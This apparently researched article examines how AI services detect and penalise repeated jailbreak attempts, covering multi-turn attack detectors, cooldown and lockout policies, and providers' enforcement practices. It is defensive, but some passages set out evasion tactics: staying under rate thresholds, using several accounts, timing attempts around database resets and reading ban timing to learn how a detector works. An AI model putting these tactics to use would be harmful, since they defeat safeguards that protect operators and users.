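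The amount of warning depends on what counts as a harmful answer. Yan and colleagues used three automated classifiers and counted an answer as harmful if at least two agreed. When one classifier was enough, SafeDream's average alarm on XGuard-Train came 1.53 turns too late. That was still earlier than the other methods compared, but an attacker may already have received something useful by then.

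Yan and colleagues also tested SafeDream without CUSUM. The false positive rate on XGuard-Train rose from 7.9% to 13.8%, but recall rose from 88.7% to 93.8%, and the warning came 1.49 turns ahead instead of 1.11. CUSUM therefore reduced false alarms partly by making the system slower and less likely to warn. Raising a threshold has a similar effect, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much CUSUM contributes.

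There is stronger evidence that the order of turns matters. When Yan and colleagues shuffled the turns, AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.633. A version that processed each turn separately scored 0.517, close to chance.

The false positive rates may not hold for real users. GPT-4o wrote the legitimate conversations on the same topics as the attacks, which made them harder to distinguish from attacks than ordinary traffic would be. But Yan and colleagues replaced any conversation that one of their three classifiers labelled harmful, which removed some of the cases most likely to cause false alarms. The attacks in XGuard-Train averaged about five turns, so the tests are also weak evidence about false alarms in long conversations, where a CUSUM total has more time to rise.

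SafeDream needs access to the model's internal layers, so a company that buys access through an API can't use it. A provider would have to adapt and retrain it for each model family. Yan and colleagues tested only one model.

### Watching for fewer refusals

An observer can see a model's refusals without access to its internal layers. The Conversational Risk Accumulation framework (Mishra and colleagues, July 2026) uses refusals to detect users who gradually wear down a model's resistance. It combines the decline in refusals with measures of how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose and how much sensitive information the model has revealed.

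To calculate the refusal signal, the system marks each reply 1 if it contains a refusal and 0 otherwise. It then fits a straight line to the marks in a sliding window (six turns by default). The signal is the negative of the line's slope, so it is positive when refusals become less common.

Suppose the model refuses three times and then complies three times. The marks are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the line falls by 0.26 per turn, so the signal is 0.26. If the model continues to comply, the signal drops to 0.23, then 0.14, then zero. By then the attacker has received six answers in a row, and the window no longer contains any trace of the switch from refusal to compliance. A system therefore has to record the peak or act on it promptly.

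The signal is also zero if the model refuses all six requests, so it cannot detect a student who keeps asking for the solution and being refused. This makes it a poor substitute for counting blocked prompts. It could also misjudge a legitimate user who asks more clearly after the model wrongly refuses their first questions.

A wider window is less sensitive to one unusual reply but slower to respond. In simulated conversations, Mishra and colleagues found a practical range of four to 10 turns. They state that detection takes at least a full window after refusals begin to decline, but their formula can respond sooner. In the example, the signal peaks after three compliant replies.

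The reference version identifies refusals by searching for stock words and phrases, with an adjustment for unsafe content. Mishra and colleagues compared its output with that of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and the two matched on only 11.5% of 200 samples. This is an imperfect check because Llama Guard classifies whether a conversation is unsafe, not whether the model refused. Still, it shows that the keyword signal cannot replace a safety classifier.

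### A benchmark with sessions of equal length

A detector can appear to recognise attacks when it is only measuring conversation length. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case in a public collection of 1,800 sessions. Every gradual attack had three user turns and every other session had one, so counting turns alone gave an AUROC of 1.

They built CRA-Bench to remove this shortcut. It contains 600 attack sessions and 600 legitimate ones on matching topics, each with eight user turns. The attacks split a forbidden request into parts, wear down the model's refusals, or collect facts about a person bit by bit.

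A weighted sum of the three signals had an AUROC of only 0.598 on this benchmark. To catch 90% of the attacks, it had to flag two thirds of the legitimate sessions. Removing the refusal signal left the AUROC at 0.598, even though a third of the attacks were designed to wear down refusals. On a later version with five types of attack, the best weighting gave the refusal signal 95% of the total weight and reached an AUROC of 0.784. The refusal signal may therefore help detect some attacks, but the evidence is mixed.

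Mishra and colleagues got better results from CRA-Net, a small neural network that learns how the signals and a few other features develop over a session. Its AUROC was 0.993 on the first version of the benchmark but fell to 0.829 when a language model reworded the templates used to generate the sessions, so part of the original score came from recognising particular phrasings.

CRA-Net also performed poorly on unfamiliar types of attack. Mishra and colleagues trained it on four of the five types and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each type. The AUROC averaged 0.628. It was 1.000 for attacks that wear down refusals but 0.339, worse than guessing, for attacks that split a request into parts.

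### The test on human-written attacks

Mishra and colleagues then tested CRA-Net on 750 attacks that they describe as human-written and 222 real conversations between users and chatbots. Every session had three user turns. CRA-Net, which had been trained only on the synthetic benchmark, reached an AUROC of 0.919.

However, GPT-4 wrote most of the "human-written" attacks. They come from *CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to expand single harmful prompts into three-turn dialogues. People revised a dialogue only when GPT-4's own safeguards interfered. Real users wrote the legitimate messages, so some of CRA-Net's success may come from differences in style between GPT-4 and those users.

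The attacks are also a poor test of the refusal signal. Yu and colleagues put the harmful question in the last turn and disguised it with a reference to an earlier turn, such as "a person with this condition" instead of the name of the illness. The earlier turns provide context and aren't repeated attempts to overcome refusals. Three turns would also fill only half of the default six-turn window.

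CRA-Net ranked conversations well on Mishra and colleagues' synthetic data, with an AUROC of 0.919, but its detection was not useful at the threshold they had set. It caught only 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the legitimate conversations. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks, but to reach 90% recall, CRA-Net would have had to flag 16.2% of the legitimate conversations.

Among existing safety classifiers tested on the same data, Qwen3Guard, which reads the full transcript, had an AUROC of 0.997, while Llama Guard 3 had 0.695. Mishra and colleagues recommend CRA-Net for services that need a fast score after every turn and a record of which signals raised it, but they don't claim it is more accurate than Qwen3Guard.

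They also recommend setting the threshold using ordinary conversations instead of attacks, so that the operator directly controls the number of false alarms. In their test of this approach, a variant of CRA-Net with a threshold of 0.492 flagged none of 1,000 ordinary conversations and caught every attack in the benchmark's test set. At a threshold of 0.476, it flagged all 1,000. Because the two thresholds are so close, a slight change in how users write could cause the detector to flag every ordinary conversation.

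## Moving from warning to lockout and back

A tracking system can start with a mild, reversible response and become more severe only if the behaviour continues. To do this, it stores a state for each account alongside the account's prompt history. The table shows an example policy for the tutor, based on counts of similar refused prompts instead of points.

| State | What the user gets | What moves the account up | What moves it down |
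|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Full service | Three similar refused prompts in 10 minutes lead to a warning | – |
| Warned | Full service and a message about the rule | Five similar refused prompts in 10 minutes start a cooldown | Seven clean days |
| Cooldown | No service for 15 minutes, then 30, then 60 and so on | The third cooldown sends the case to a reviewer, who can lock the account | The timer ends and the account returns to "warned" |
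| Locked | No service | – | A long timer ends or an appeal succeeds |

A clean day is one with fewer than two similar refused prompts.

Suppose the first student asks for the solution to exercise 4 at 20:00, 20:02 and 20:04. The tutor refuses each time and shows a warning after the third request. Two more requests, at 20:06 and 20:08, start a cooldown that lasts until 20:23.

By then, all five refusals are more than 10 minutes old, so the sliding window is empty. But the system has stored the first cooldown, so the student doesn't start over with a clean record. Five more requests lead to a 30-minute block, and another five lead to a 60-minute block and a review. The reviewer reads all 15 requests, finds only a student avoiding homework, and leaves the account open.

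The student's next cooldown would now last 120 minutes. Each run of seven clean days takes the account down one step, so the next cooldown would drop to 60 minutes after one week, 30 after two and 15 after three. After the fourth week, the account is back to normal.

The second student, who rewords a question because the explanations made no sense, stays in the normal state as long as the tutor answers. If the filter wrongly refuses three of the questions, the student sees a warning but can keep working.

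### Why stepping down needs a lower threshold

If the same threshold triggers and lifts a lockout, an account near that threshold can switch repeatedly between warning and lockout. Thermostats avoid this problem by leaving a gap between their two thresholds, which engineers call hysteresis. For example, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

Suppose the tutor used the decaying score from the previous section, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and treated an account as warned whenever its score was above 2.5. If a student sends a forbidden request every six minutes, the score eventually rises to 2.94 at each refusal and falls below 2.5 about two minutes later, so the account returns to normal and is warned again ten times an hour. If the system treats each return to normal as a recovery, the student never gets past the first step, but if it treats each warning as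 a new violation, someone whose score hovers around the threshold quickly ends up in a cooldown.

With a lower threshold of 1 for stepping down, the student gets one warning that stays in force, because the score never drops below 1.94 between requests. Once the student stops, the account returns to normal in about 16 minutes.

The tutor's policy has a similar gap. Three similar refusals in 10 minutes move an account up, while moving down requires a week in which no day has more than one refusal. Allowing one a day matters because filters make mistakes. If a filter wrongly refused a student at random about once a week, the student would have only a 37% chance in a given week of meeting a rule that required seven days without a refusal.

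The gap also keeps wrongly warned users in the warned state for longer. This does little harm if they still have full service, but more if their service is restricted.

### What the policy costs an attacker

The next table shows how many attempts an attacker can make in the first 24 hours under different rules. It assumes that each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.01 and that the system recognises every rewording as similar. Within a burst, the attacker makes one attempt a minute.

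| Rule and attacker's approach | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| No tracking | 1,440 | Over 99.9% |
| Every cooldown lasts 15 minutes | 380 | 98% |
| Cooldowns double | 35 | 30% |
| Cooldowns double, and a reviewer locks the account at the third | 15 | 14% |
| Attacker stops at four attempts in any 10 minutes | 576 | 99.7% |
| Attacker stops at two attempts in any 10 minutes | 288 | 94% |

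Doubling has such a large effect because the cooldowns soon add up to more than a day. The first six last 15, 30, 60, 120, 240 and 480 minutes, so the seventh burst of five attempts begins after about 16 hours. The next cooldown lasts another 16 hours, past the end of the day.

Doubling also limits the damage from slow reviews. If an attacker starts at 18:00 on Friday and nobody looks at the case until 9:00 on Monday, the attacker can make only 40 attempts, which gives a 33% chance of success.

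But the last two rows show a serious weakness in the policy. An attacker who makes two attempts every 10 minutes never receives a warning and gets eight times as many attempts as one who keeps triggering cooldowns. The tutor therefore needs a second limit over a longer period. If 20 similar refusals in 24 hours also started a cooldown, an attacker avoiding cooldowns could make only 19 attempts a day, for a 17% chance of success. Over a week, the chance would still reach 74%.

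These figures also assume a single account. With ten accounts and doubling cooldowns, an attacker gets 350 attempts in the first day and a 97% chance of success. If the system recognises only half of the rewordings, one account gets at least 70 attempts and about a 50% chance of success.

### Warnings and intermediate steps

A warning tells an honest user which rule the tutor is applying and what will happen next. A student who thought the tutor had misunderstood the request learns that rewording it won't help and can ask for a hint instead. The warning should therefore name what is forbidden, such as a finished solution, and suggest something the tutor can do.

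An attacker who receives a warning learns that the system has recognised several attempts as similar. They can then change the wording and watch for another warning to work out what the similarity check misses. The operator can make this harder by leaving similarity scores and matching phrases out of the warning. Hiding the limit of three is less useful, because anyone with a spare account can discover it in a few minutes.

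Between a warning and a cooldown, the operator can add friction, such as a puzzle that is hard for a script to solve or a delay before each reply. A fixed delay of 30 seconds would annoy a student but still allow 2,880 prompts a day, so a delay has to grow to have much effect on a patient attacker.

A stricter filter for warned accounts makes each attempt less likely to succeed. If it lowers the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 0.2%, the chance that at least one of the 35 attempts allowed by doubling cooldowns succeeds falls from about 30% to 7%. But it also refuses more legitimate prompts. If those refusals count towards a cooldown, a false warning makes the next penalty more likely. The system can avoid this by counting only prompts that the normal filter would also have refused.

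Switching a suspicious user to a weaker model makes sense when the danger lies in what the stronger model can do. For example, a weaker model might give a vague or wrong answer to a request for help with a cyberattack. Switching would not protect the tutor, because almost any current model can solve a beginner's programming exercise. A weaker model may also be easier to jailbreak, and it gives wrongly flagged users worse answers, perhaps without their knowing why.

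### Immediate and delayed bans

The timing of an account ban can reveal how the detector works. Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who opens accounts only to learn which images their detector's secret encoder treats as similar. The attacker sends a series of images and notes which one triggers the ban.

The most efficient version begins with 50 queries, the number the detector needs for a comparison. Each later query has about a 1 in 18 chance of triggering a ban. On average, an account lasts 68 queries and gives the attacker 5.6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Chen and colleagues expected an attacker would still need thousands of accounts to learn enough about the encoder.

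To make this harder, they suggested banning the user after a random number of further queries. They also analysed bans that take effect only at fixed points in an account's history. If the service waits until the account's query count reaches the next power of two, such as 64 or 128, each ban reveals at most 4.4 bits. But the attacker may get up to twice as many queries from each account, so an attack might need only half as many accounts.

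A second schedule places each possible ban point 10% later than the one before. Their best attack would need about 88 accounts instead of 97, and each ban would reveal at most 6.7 bits. This maximum is higher than the 5.6 bits revealed by the attack on immediate bans, so it doesn't prove that the second schedule would hinder that attack.

On a chatbot, the extra attempts help the attacker more. If a service bans an account after five failed jailbreaks and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, delaying the ban by a random zero to four attempts raises the attacker's overall chance from about 5% to about 7%. The service could avoid the increase by refusing every prompt during the delay, but an alert attacker would notice.

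Delayed bans also make the rules harder for honest users to understand, because the prompt just before the ban may be harmless. The tutor already warns students, so it gains little from hiding its reaction and should act immediately. Delay is more useful against organised attackers studying a secret detector.

### Keeping the history after a detection

Clearing the history after a detection, as Chen and colleagues suggested, suits a system that bans the account but not a tutor that only issues a warning. The Blacklight paper argues that even a ban doesn't stop an attacker who has other accounts. In its tests, Chen and colleagues' detector flagged only 1.0% to 1.8% of the queries in each attack. The paper attributes this low rate to clearing the history, which it says the detector does because searching a long history takes a lot of computation.

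Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) give a formula that explains the low rate in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, which uses the same kind of detector against attackers who make an image classifier perform a different task, such as solving CAPTCHAs. A detector that needs k earlier queries and forgets them after each detection can flag at most one query in every k + 1. With k = 50, the maximum is 1 in 51, or just under 2%.

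Zheng and colleagues cleared the history in their experiments because they assumed that a banned attacker would return on a new account and that the service would not recognise them. This is a fair way to simulate a change of account, but it doesn't mean that a service should delete records it could still use.

Blacklight keeps its records after a detection and rejects each suspicious query without banning anyone. This works only if the detector catches most of an attack's queries. In the 2020 tests on small images, it flagged at least 96% of the queries in four of the five attacks and 69% in the fifth. Li and colleagues considered giving suspected attackers misleading answers but decided against it because it requires more computation and record-keeping, and the service must avoid accidentally giving an attacker a correct answer.

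Even Blacklight has to clear its database periodically, for example once a day. An attacker who knows this can stop after each rejection and continue after the next reset. In the 2020 tests, the fastest attack of this kind needed an average of 1,092 resets, or about three years. The same tactic would work much faster against a chatbot. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, a jailbreaker making one attempt a day would succeed after 100 days on average.

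### Lessons from password lockouts

Websites have long had to limit repeated guesses at passwords. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, allows at most 100 consecutive failures with one login method on an account. The service must then disable that method until the user registers it again. Agencies can set a lower limit.

The limit of 100 is a compromise between the risk of a correct guess and the trouble of recovering an account. One hundred guesses at a random six-digit code have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the right one. If each jailbreak attempt succeeds 1% of the time, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, so AI services need much lower limits.

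Lockouts can also be used to deny service to an account's real owner, since anyone who knows the username can type wrong passwords until the website locks the account. CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, which reproduces a US government security requirement, explains that automatic lockouts are usually temporary for this reason. The requirement also allows a longer wait before the next login, a lock that only an administrator can remove, or an alert to the administrator.

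To make it harder for an attacker to lock out a victim, NIST suggests increasing the wait after each failed attempt, for example from 30 seconds up to an hour. The service can also add a test for bots or check whether the location, browser and timing are normal for that user. The web-security organisation OWASP also recommends growing delays and temporary "soft" lockouts in its requirement *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, with a limit of 100 failed attempts an hour per account.

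This attack is harder against the tutor because an outsider usually can't send prompts from a student's account without logging in. It becomes possible with a stolen API key or an unattended computer. If the tutor tracked prompts by network address, one student could get a whole classroom blocked. Indirect prompt injection could also get a victim blocked, so the system should not count text from outside documents as the user's own attempts.

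A password is either right or wrong, while a refused prompt may be an attack, a misunderstanding or a mistake by the filter. A correct password is good evidence that the owner is trying to log in, so NIST recommends that services ignore earlier failures after a successful login. A harmless question about loops is weak evidence of whether the student will ask for the solution again, so it shouldn't reset the count.

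Fingerprint and face recognition are a closer comparison because they also rely on a similarity threshold and can reject the right person. NIST requires these systems to accept no more than one impostor in 10,000 and recommends that they reject the real user less than 5% of the time. After five consecutive failures, a system that can't detect fakes such as copied fingerprints must delay each further attempt by at least 30 seconds. After 50, it must disable the biometric method and offer another way to log in if one is available.

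Trying again often fixes a biometric error, since the finger may have been in the wrong place. Rewording a prompt is less likely to help when the filter handles the whole topic badly. An honest student could easily receive five wrong refusals in a row, so the count alone is much weaker evidence of bad intent than it appears. The tutor could also offer another route, such as a link to the course teacher.

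### Restoring access

Cooldowns end automatically, so honest users don't have to prove anything and staff don't have to spend time on them. But attackers also regain access, so the account's state after the block matters as much as the block's length. Suppose a lockout comes after 15 attempts and ends after 30 days. If the account then returns to normal, an attacker can make about 180 attempts a year, with an 84% chance of success. If five more refusals are enough to lock it again, the attacker can make only about 70 attempts, with a 50% chance of success.

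Decay lowers an account's score or state while its owner can still use the service. An attacker can exploit this by leaving the account idle for seven days. The tutor could count only days with normal use, but then a student who went on holiday after a false warning would still have the warning when they returned. Attackers can avoid the wait anyway by using extra accounts, so it seems reasonable to count idle days for the sake of honest users.

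An identity check helps when someone has stolen an account. Once the owner has regained control, the operator can remove the thief's prompts from the history. Identity checks also make it harder for a banned person to open a new account. But they don't reveal why someone sent a prompt, so the first student can pass one and still want the solution.

Correcting a false judgement about someone's prompts usually requires an appeal to a human reviewer, who needs the full text of the prompts and the model's replies. A locked-out user needs a way to appeal without logging in. If the appeal succeeds, the operator should delete the mistaken refusals and restore the account to its earlier state. Otherwise, the next false alarm will bring a longer block.

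### Article 23 of the Digital Services Act

Article 23 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) offers a model for dealing with repeated violations. When users frequently provide "manifestly illegal content", an online platform must warn them and then suspend its service to them for a reasonable period.

Before suspending anyone, the platform must assess the individual case by considering the number of violations in a given period, their share of the user's activity, how serious they were, and what the user intended, if it can tell. Platforms must also suspend processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, again after a warning.

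However, Article 23 probably doesn't cover lockouts for probing an AI chat service. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, which reproduces this part of the law, lists the article among the additional duties of online platforms. These platforms store information from their users and spread it to the public at their request. A private prompt isn't spread to the public, and asking for the solution to exercise 4 isn't illegal. According to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope and definitions*, sharing within a school usually doesn't make a service a platform, so the tutor probably wouldn't become one by letting classmates share chats.

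On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, with additional duties that apply by January 2027. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists Reddit and Roblox separately, as very large online platforms. Search engines must assess and reduce risks to society, but Article 23 applies to platforms.

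The legal position of ChatGPT's other functions is less clear. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on web search and leaves open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They add that the Commission and OpenAI's own reports have treated ChatGPT as an online search engine since 2024. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports less specifically that ChatGPT already had general duties under the rules for "online platforms and search engines", which might seem to include Article 23.

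Some AI services have features of a platform. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hybrid, partly because it offers custom applications. If users can publish these applications, Article 23 might apply to someone who repeatedly publishes illegal ones, but it wouldn't cover private prompts. A chatbot built into a social network could also be treated differently. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* gave Grok as an example.

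Even where the law doesn't apply, its criteria can help a reviewer decide whether to lock an account. Fifteen refused requests out of 20 suggest a more determined attempt than 15 out of 600. The number of refusals still matters, because harmless questions lower the proportion. Intent is harder to judge, but a student who removes the word "solution" after each refusal is probably trying to avoid the filter, while one who asks why a loop never ends probably wants help. The seriousness of the request should also affect how quickly the operator acts. The tutor's operator can wait for three cooldowns before involving a reviewer, while the operator of a service for biologists might involve one after the first detailed request to make a virus more transmissible.

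## What AI services do about repeated violations

Large AI providers respond to repeated violations with steps much like the tutor's, but don't publish rules that would let a user predict the next step. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic don't say how many refused prompts lead to a suspension, and their policy and help pages don't explain whether they compare the wording or meaning of successive prompts. As a result, outsiders can't judge how well the limits work.

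| Service | What can trigger a penalty | Counting period | What follows | How access returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft healthcare agent service | Several problematic prompts | "A short period" | Block on the user or the conversation | The organisation running the chatbot lifts the block |
| Azure OpenAI | Frequent, severe or apparently intentional abuse | Unpublished | Email, then suspension or termination | The customer explains, fixes the problem or appeals |
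| ChatGPT, general rules | Violations that continue after a warning | Unpublished | Restrictions or permanent closure | Appeal |
| ChatGPT, requests for child sexual abuse material | A single request | None needed | End of the chat, often a temporary suspension | The suspension ends, or an appeal succeeds |
| Claude | Suspected violations of the usage policy | Unpublished | Warning, throttling, limits, suspension or termination | Appeal |
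| Gemini | Repeated violations | Not reported | Restrictions on Gemini, sometimes on the Google account | Appeal |

### Microsoft

The closest match to the tutor's policy is Microsoft's healthcare agent service, which healthcare organisations use to build chatbots. According to Microsoft's *Abuse Monitoring*, the service blocks and logs each problematic prompt. If a user sends several in a short period, the service stops giving that user AI-generated answers. The organisation can see the prompts and blocked users in an online portal, and can unblock those users.

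The service can block a person only if they have signed in. Otherwise it blocks the conversation, so someone probing anonymously can presumably continue in a new one.

Before connecting the chatbot to an OpenAI model, the organisation must turn on filters for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and jailbreak attempts, because the abuse monitoring relies on them. Only the jailbreak filter detects attempts to get past safeguards, while the others flag messages by topic. A patient who describes injuring themselves in several messages might so lose access just when they need help. An administrator can reverse the block, but only after noticing it or hearing from the patient.

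A further check identifies questions that aren't legitimate healthcare inquiries, and the chatbot doesn't answer them. Microsoft doesn't say whether these questions also count towards a block. If they do, a patient could lose access by asking harmless questions, such as where to park.

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, tracks abuse separately for each resource, meaning one customer's installation of the service. It scores patterns of use based on how often classifiers find harmful content in prompts and replies, how severe that content is, and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Microsoft gives recurring jailbreak attempts as an example of intentional behaviour. It doesn't publish the scoring formula.

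After a high score, automated software, which may include a language model, reviews the flagged prompts before Microsoft imposes any penalty. An authorised employee may examine cases that the software can't judge confidently. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or end access if the customer does neither, or if the abuse is severe or recurring.

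The score covers the whole resource, so it doesn't identify which student made the jailbreak attempts. In March 2024, Microsoft announced a public preview of potentially abusive user detection, which is meant to help the operator find that student. According to *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024), the software gives each user a weighted score based on the results of small classifiers and language models across all harm categories. It then flags either everyone above a threshold or a fixed number of users with the highest scores.

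Suppose the tutor has 500 students and the software flags the top ten each week. In a quiet week, it would flag ten students who have done little or nothing wrong. If 40 students shared a jailbreak the following week, it would miss at least 30 of them. Flagging every student above a well-chosen threshold avoids both problems.

Microsoft scales the score from 0 to 1 and shows how it has changed, along with the number and share of each user's requests that were abusive. The customer must attach an identifier to each user's prompts and provide a database for the results. The feature doesn't penalise anyone itself, and Microsoft advises customers to check the results against other evidence before throttling or suspending a user.

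The dashboard might still not help the tutor's operator find the first student, because its categories are hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, and a request for the solution to exercise 4 fits none of them. An operator that sets its own rules therefore needs to count refusals itself.

It is unclear whether Microsoft still develops the feature. Open Skill Index's *Agent-Skills microsoft-foundry-classic*, a third-party list of documentation, puts the dashboard's page under "foundry-classic", which suggests that the dashboard belongs to an older version of Microsoft's platform. This is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether the newer version has an equivalent.

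### OpenAI

OpenAI lists attempts to bypass safety filters or other safeguards among its reasons for warning a user, so an attempt can presumably count even if it fails. A warning doesn't restrict the account by itself, but some warnings set a deadline for fixing the problem. If violations continue, OpenAI may restrict access or close the account permanently. It says that discussing a sensitive topic won't by itself lead to permanent closure. It doesn't state how many further violations it allows or how long a warning stays on the account's record.

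A user can ask for a review through a link in the notification email, or through an online form if they can't open the email. OpenAI asks for information about the account's activity, why the user thinks the decision was wrong, and the dates of any suspected unauthorised access. A review doesn't guarantee that the user will get the account back.

OpenAI also looks for patterns across conversations because, as it explains in *Our commitment to community safety*, a message that seems harmless by itself may be part of a worrying pattern that becomes clear only over time. Its examples concern violence and other real-world harm, not repeated jailbreak attempts. OpenAI has strengthened ChatGPT's ability to recognise such warning signs, but it doesn't specify there what the system stores or how it combines the evidence.

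### ChatGPT's child-safety suspensions

OpenAI has published a more detailed procedure for requests for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). When ChatGPT detects such a request, it ends the conversation and shows a warning. If the user is signed in, the conversation also disappears from their history. According to Business Today's summary of OpenAI's help article, the company may also temporarily suspend the account, in which case acknowledging the warning doesn't restore access.

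Reports differ on the suspension's length. Infobae's *ChatGPT suspenderá por 24 horas a quien busque material de abuso sexual* (2026) and Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, both based on OpenAI's November announcement, report a 24-hour pause. Business Today reports that the help article gives no standard period and mentions suspension only "in some cases". Both accounts could be accurate if 24 hours is the usual but not fixed first penalty. OpenAI emails suspended users the reason and the length.

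OpenAI acts against an account after a single request, which makes sense when the request is this serious. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions or a report to the authorities, and OpenAI may permanently close the account after a separate review.

A suspended user can appeal through a link in the email, but filing an appeal doesn't restore access. A 24-hour suspension may end before anyone decides the appeal. Business Today's summary of OpenAI's published rules doesn't cover whether a successful appeal also removes the violation from the user's record. Once the suspension ends, the user can sign in again unless another restriction applies.

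The procedure covers personal accounts in ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes, on the web and in the mobile apps. People who haven't signed in may see the warning, but OpenAI has no account to suspend. The procedure doesn't currently apply to Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces, voice mode, Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) or the desktop apps. The warnings may vary by country. OpenAI's general page on warnings and closures lists no such exclusions, so someone using an excluded product can presumably still lose their account.

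The warning is also meant to change behaviour. It explains that sexualising children causes harm even when the images are artificial, and it directs the user to specialist support. OpenAI developed this approach with researchers and charities, including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, which runs a helpline for people worried about their own behaviour. Frances Frost, a director at the foundation, said in OpenAI's announcement, as reported by Infobae, that the helpline already often receives calls from people referred by an AI chatbot. Some users therefore follow such referrals, although the calls don't show how many of them stop the behaviour.

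OpenAI says it compares uploaded files with hashes of known abuse material and uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, to look for material that isn't yet in any database. Both methods can identify abuse material in a single upload, without any history of the user's behaviour.

Alongside the new suspensions, OpenAI released its own image classifier. In a test on images uploaded by users, it flagged 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool and found about as much abuse. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 showed abuse, its precision would be 10%. The new one would flag 520 images to find the same 100, so its precision would be 19%. This fits OpenAI's statement that images flagged by the new tool were about twice as likely to show abuse. OpenAI ran the test itself. The announcement presents the classifier as a tool for vetted organisations, so it's not clear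 whether ChatGPT's suspensions depend on it.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026, allows the company to warn a user it suspects of a violation, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Anthropic doesn't promise to take these steps in order, so a serious first violation could presumably lead straight to termination.

Triggering one of Anthropic's real-time safeguards isn't in itself a violation. People working in cybersecurity or the life sciences can also apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's verification programs. A biologist in such a program should see fewer refusals, which would leave fewer false signs of probing in the account's history.

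Jailbreaking and prompt injection violate Anthropic's policy unless the company has authorised them in advance. The same part of the policy forbids using several accounts to avoid detection or to send "identical or similar inputs" that break the rules. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measures similarity. Banned users may not return through a new or existing account, and other users may not give them access.

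A separate rule, new in November, prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* quotes Anthropic as saying the rule is for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". It doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark themes in creative writing, or testing and research. Anthropic has a different reason for this rule than for penalising jailbreaks. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic bans sustained abuse of Claude AI models* reports that the rule is part of the company's research into AI welfare, and that the company is "highly uncertain" whether its models can suffer.

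Someone can break one of these rules without breaking the other. A person who politely sends 50 versions of a request for malware is trying to get past Claude's safeguards, but has an obvious purpose and isn't being cruel. Insulting Claude for hours without asking for anything forbidden isn't probing. A detector that treats hostile language as a sign of jailbreaking would confuse the two.

It would also flag many ordinary users. Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users* describes the company Searchable's analysis of more than eight million messages that US volunteers sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude over a year. A third of the users had sent at least one swear word, insult or slur. The most common trigger was a chatbot's failure to follow instructions, which accounted for 19% of the derogatory messages. Refused requests were another trigger, so an honest user whom a filter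 has wrongly refused may well become rude on the next attempt.

Anthropic enforces the cruelty rule mainly by letting Claude end the conversation. It introduced this ability for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in August 2025, as a last resort after attempts to redirect the user had failed. The ability is now available on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The user can normally start a new chat immediately, or edit and retry earlier messages.

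Ending a conversation would therefore do little by itself against probing. A user can conveniently test small changes in wording by editing an earlier message. Anthropic has to act on the account to limit the number of attempts.

Anthropic reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reports for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). These totals don't measure how many people repeatedly broke the usage policy, because Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as being opened from countries it doesn't serve.

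To appeal, a user logs in with the banned account and fills out a form. A user who has lost control of the account can't reach the form this way. Users banned from Anthropic's consumer plans for breaking the usage policy can also log in to export their data or delete the account. This reduces the harm of a mistaken ban, because they can recover their conversations while the appeal is pending.

### Google

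According to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, Google may restrict a user's access to Gemini after repeated violations, and in some cases this affects the user's whole Google account. For someone who keeps their email and documents there, that could be much worse than losing a chatbot. A mistaken restriction would also do more harm, so Google has a reason to require stronger evidence before extending it to other services.

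Users can appeal by following the instructions in the restriction email or notice, and some of Google's developer tools have their own appeal forms. Kiến Thức doesn't report how many violations Google allows or how long each one counts. Kiến Thức recommends regularly downloading Gemini data through Google Takeout, Google's export service, while the account still works.

### Disputed suspensions

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher who posts online as log4j. About two days earlier, log4j had published a series of posts about gaining full control of their own Samsung television to see what data it collected. CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026) reports that OpenAI's email gave "Cyber Abuse" as the reason and included an appeal button, but didn't identify the activity that broke the rules.

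log4j denies having used OpenAI's tools to find or exploit vulnerabilities. By this account, they only reverse-engineered software on their own computer, which means taking finished programs apart to learn how they work. In Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*, log4j blames a primitive classifier for the ban. They also claim to have lost about $500.

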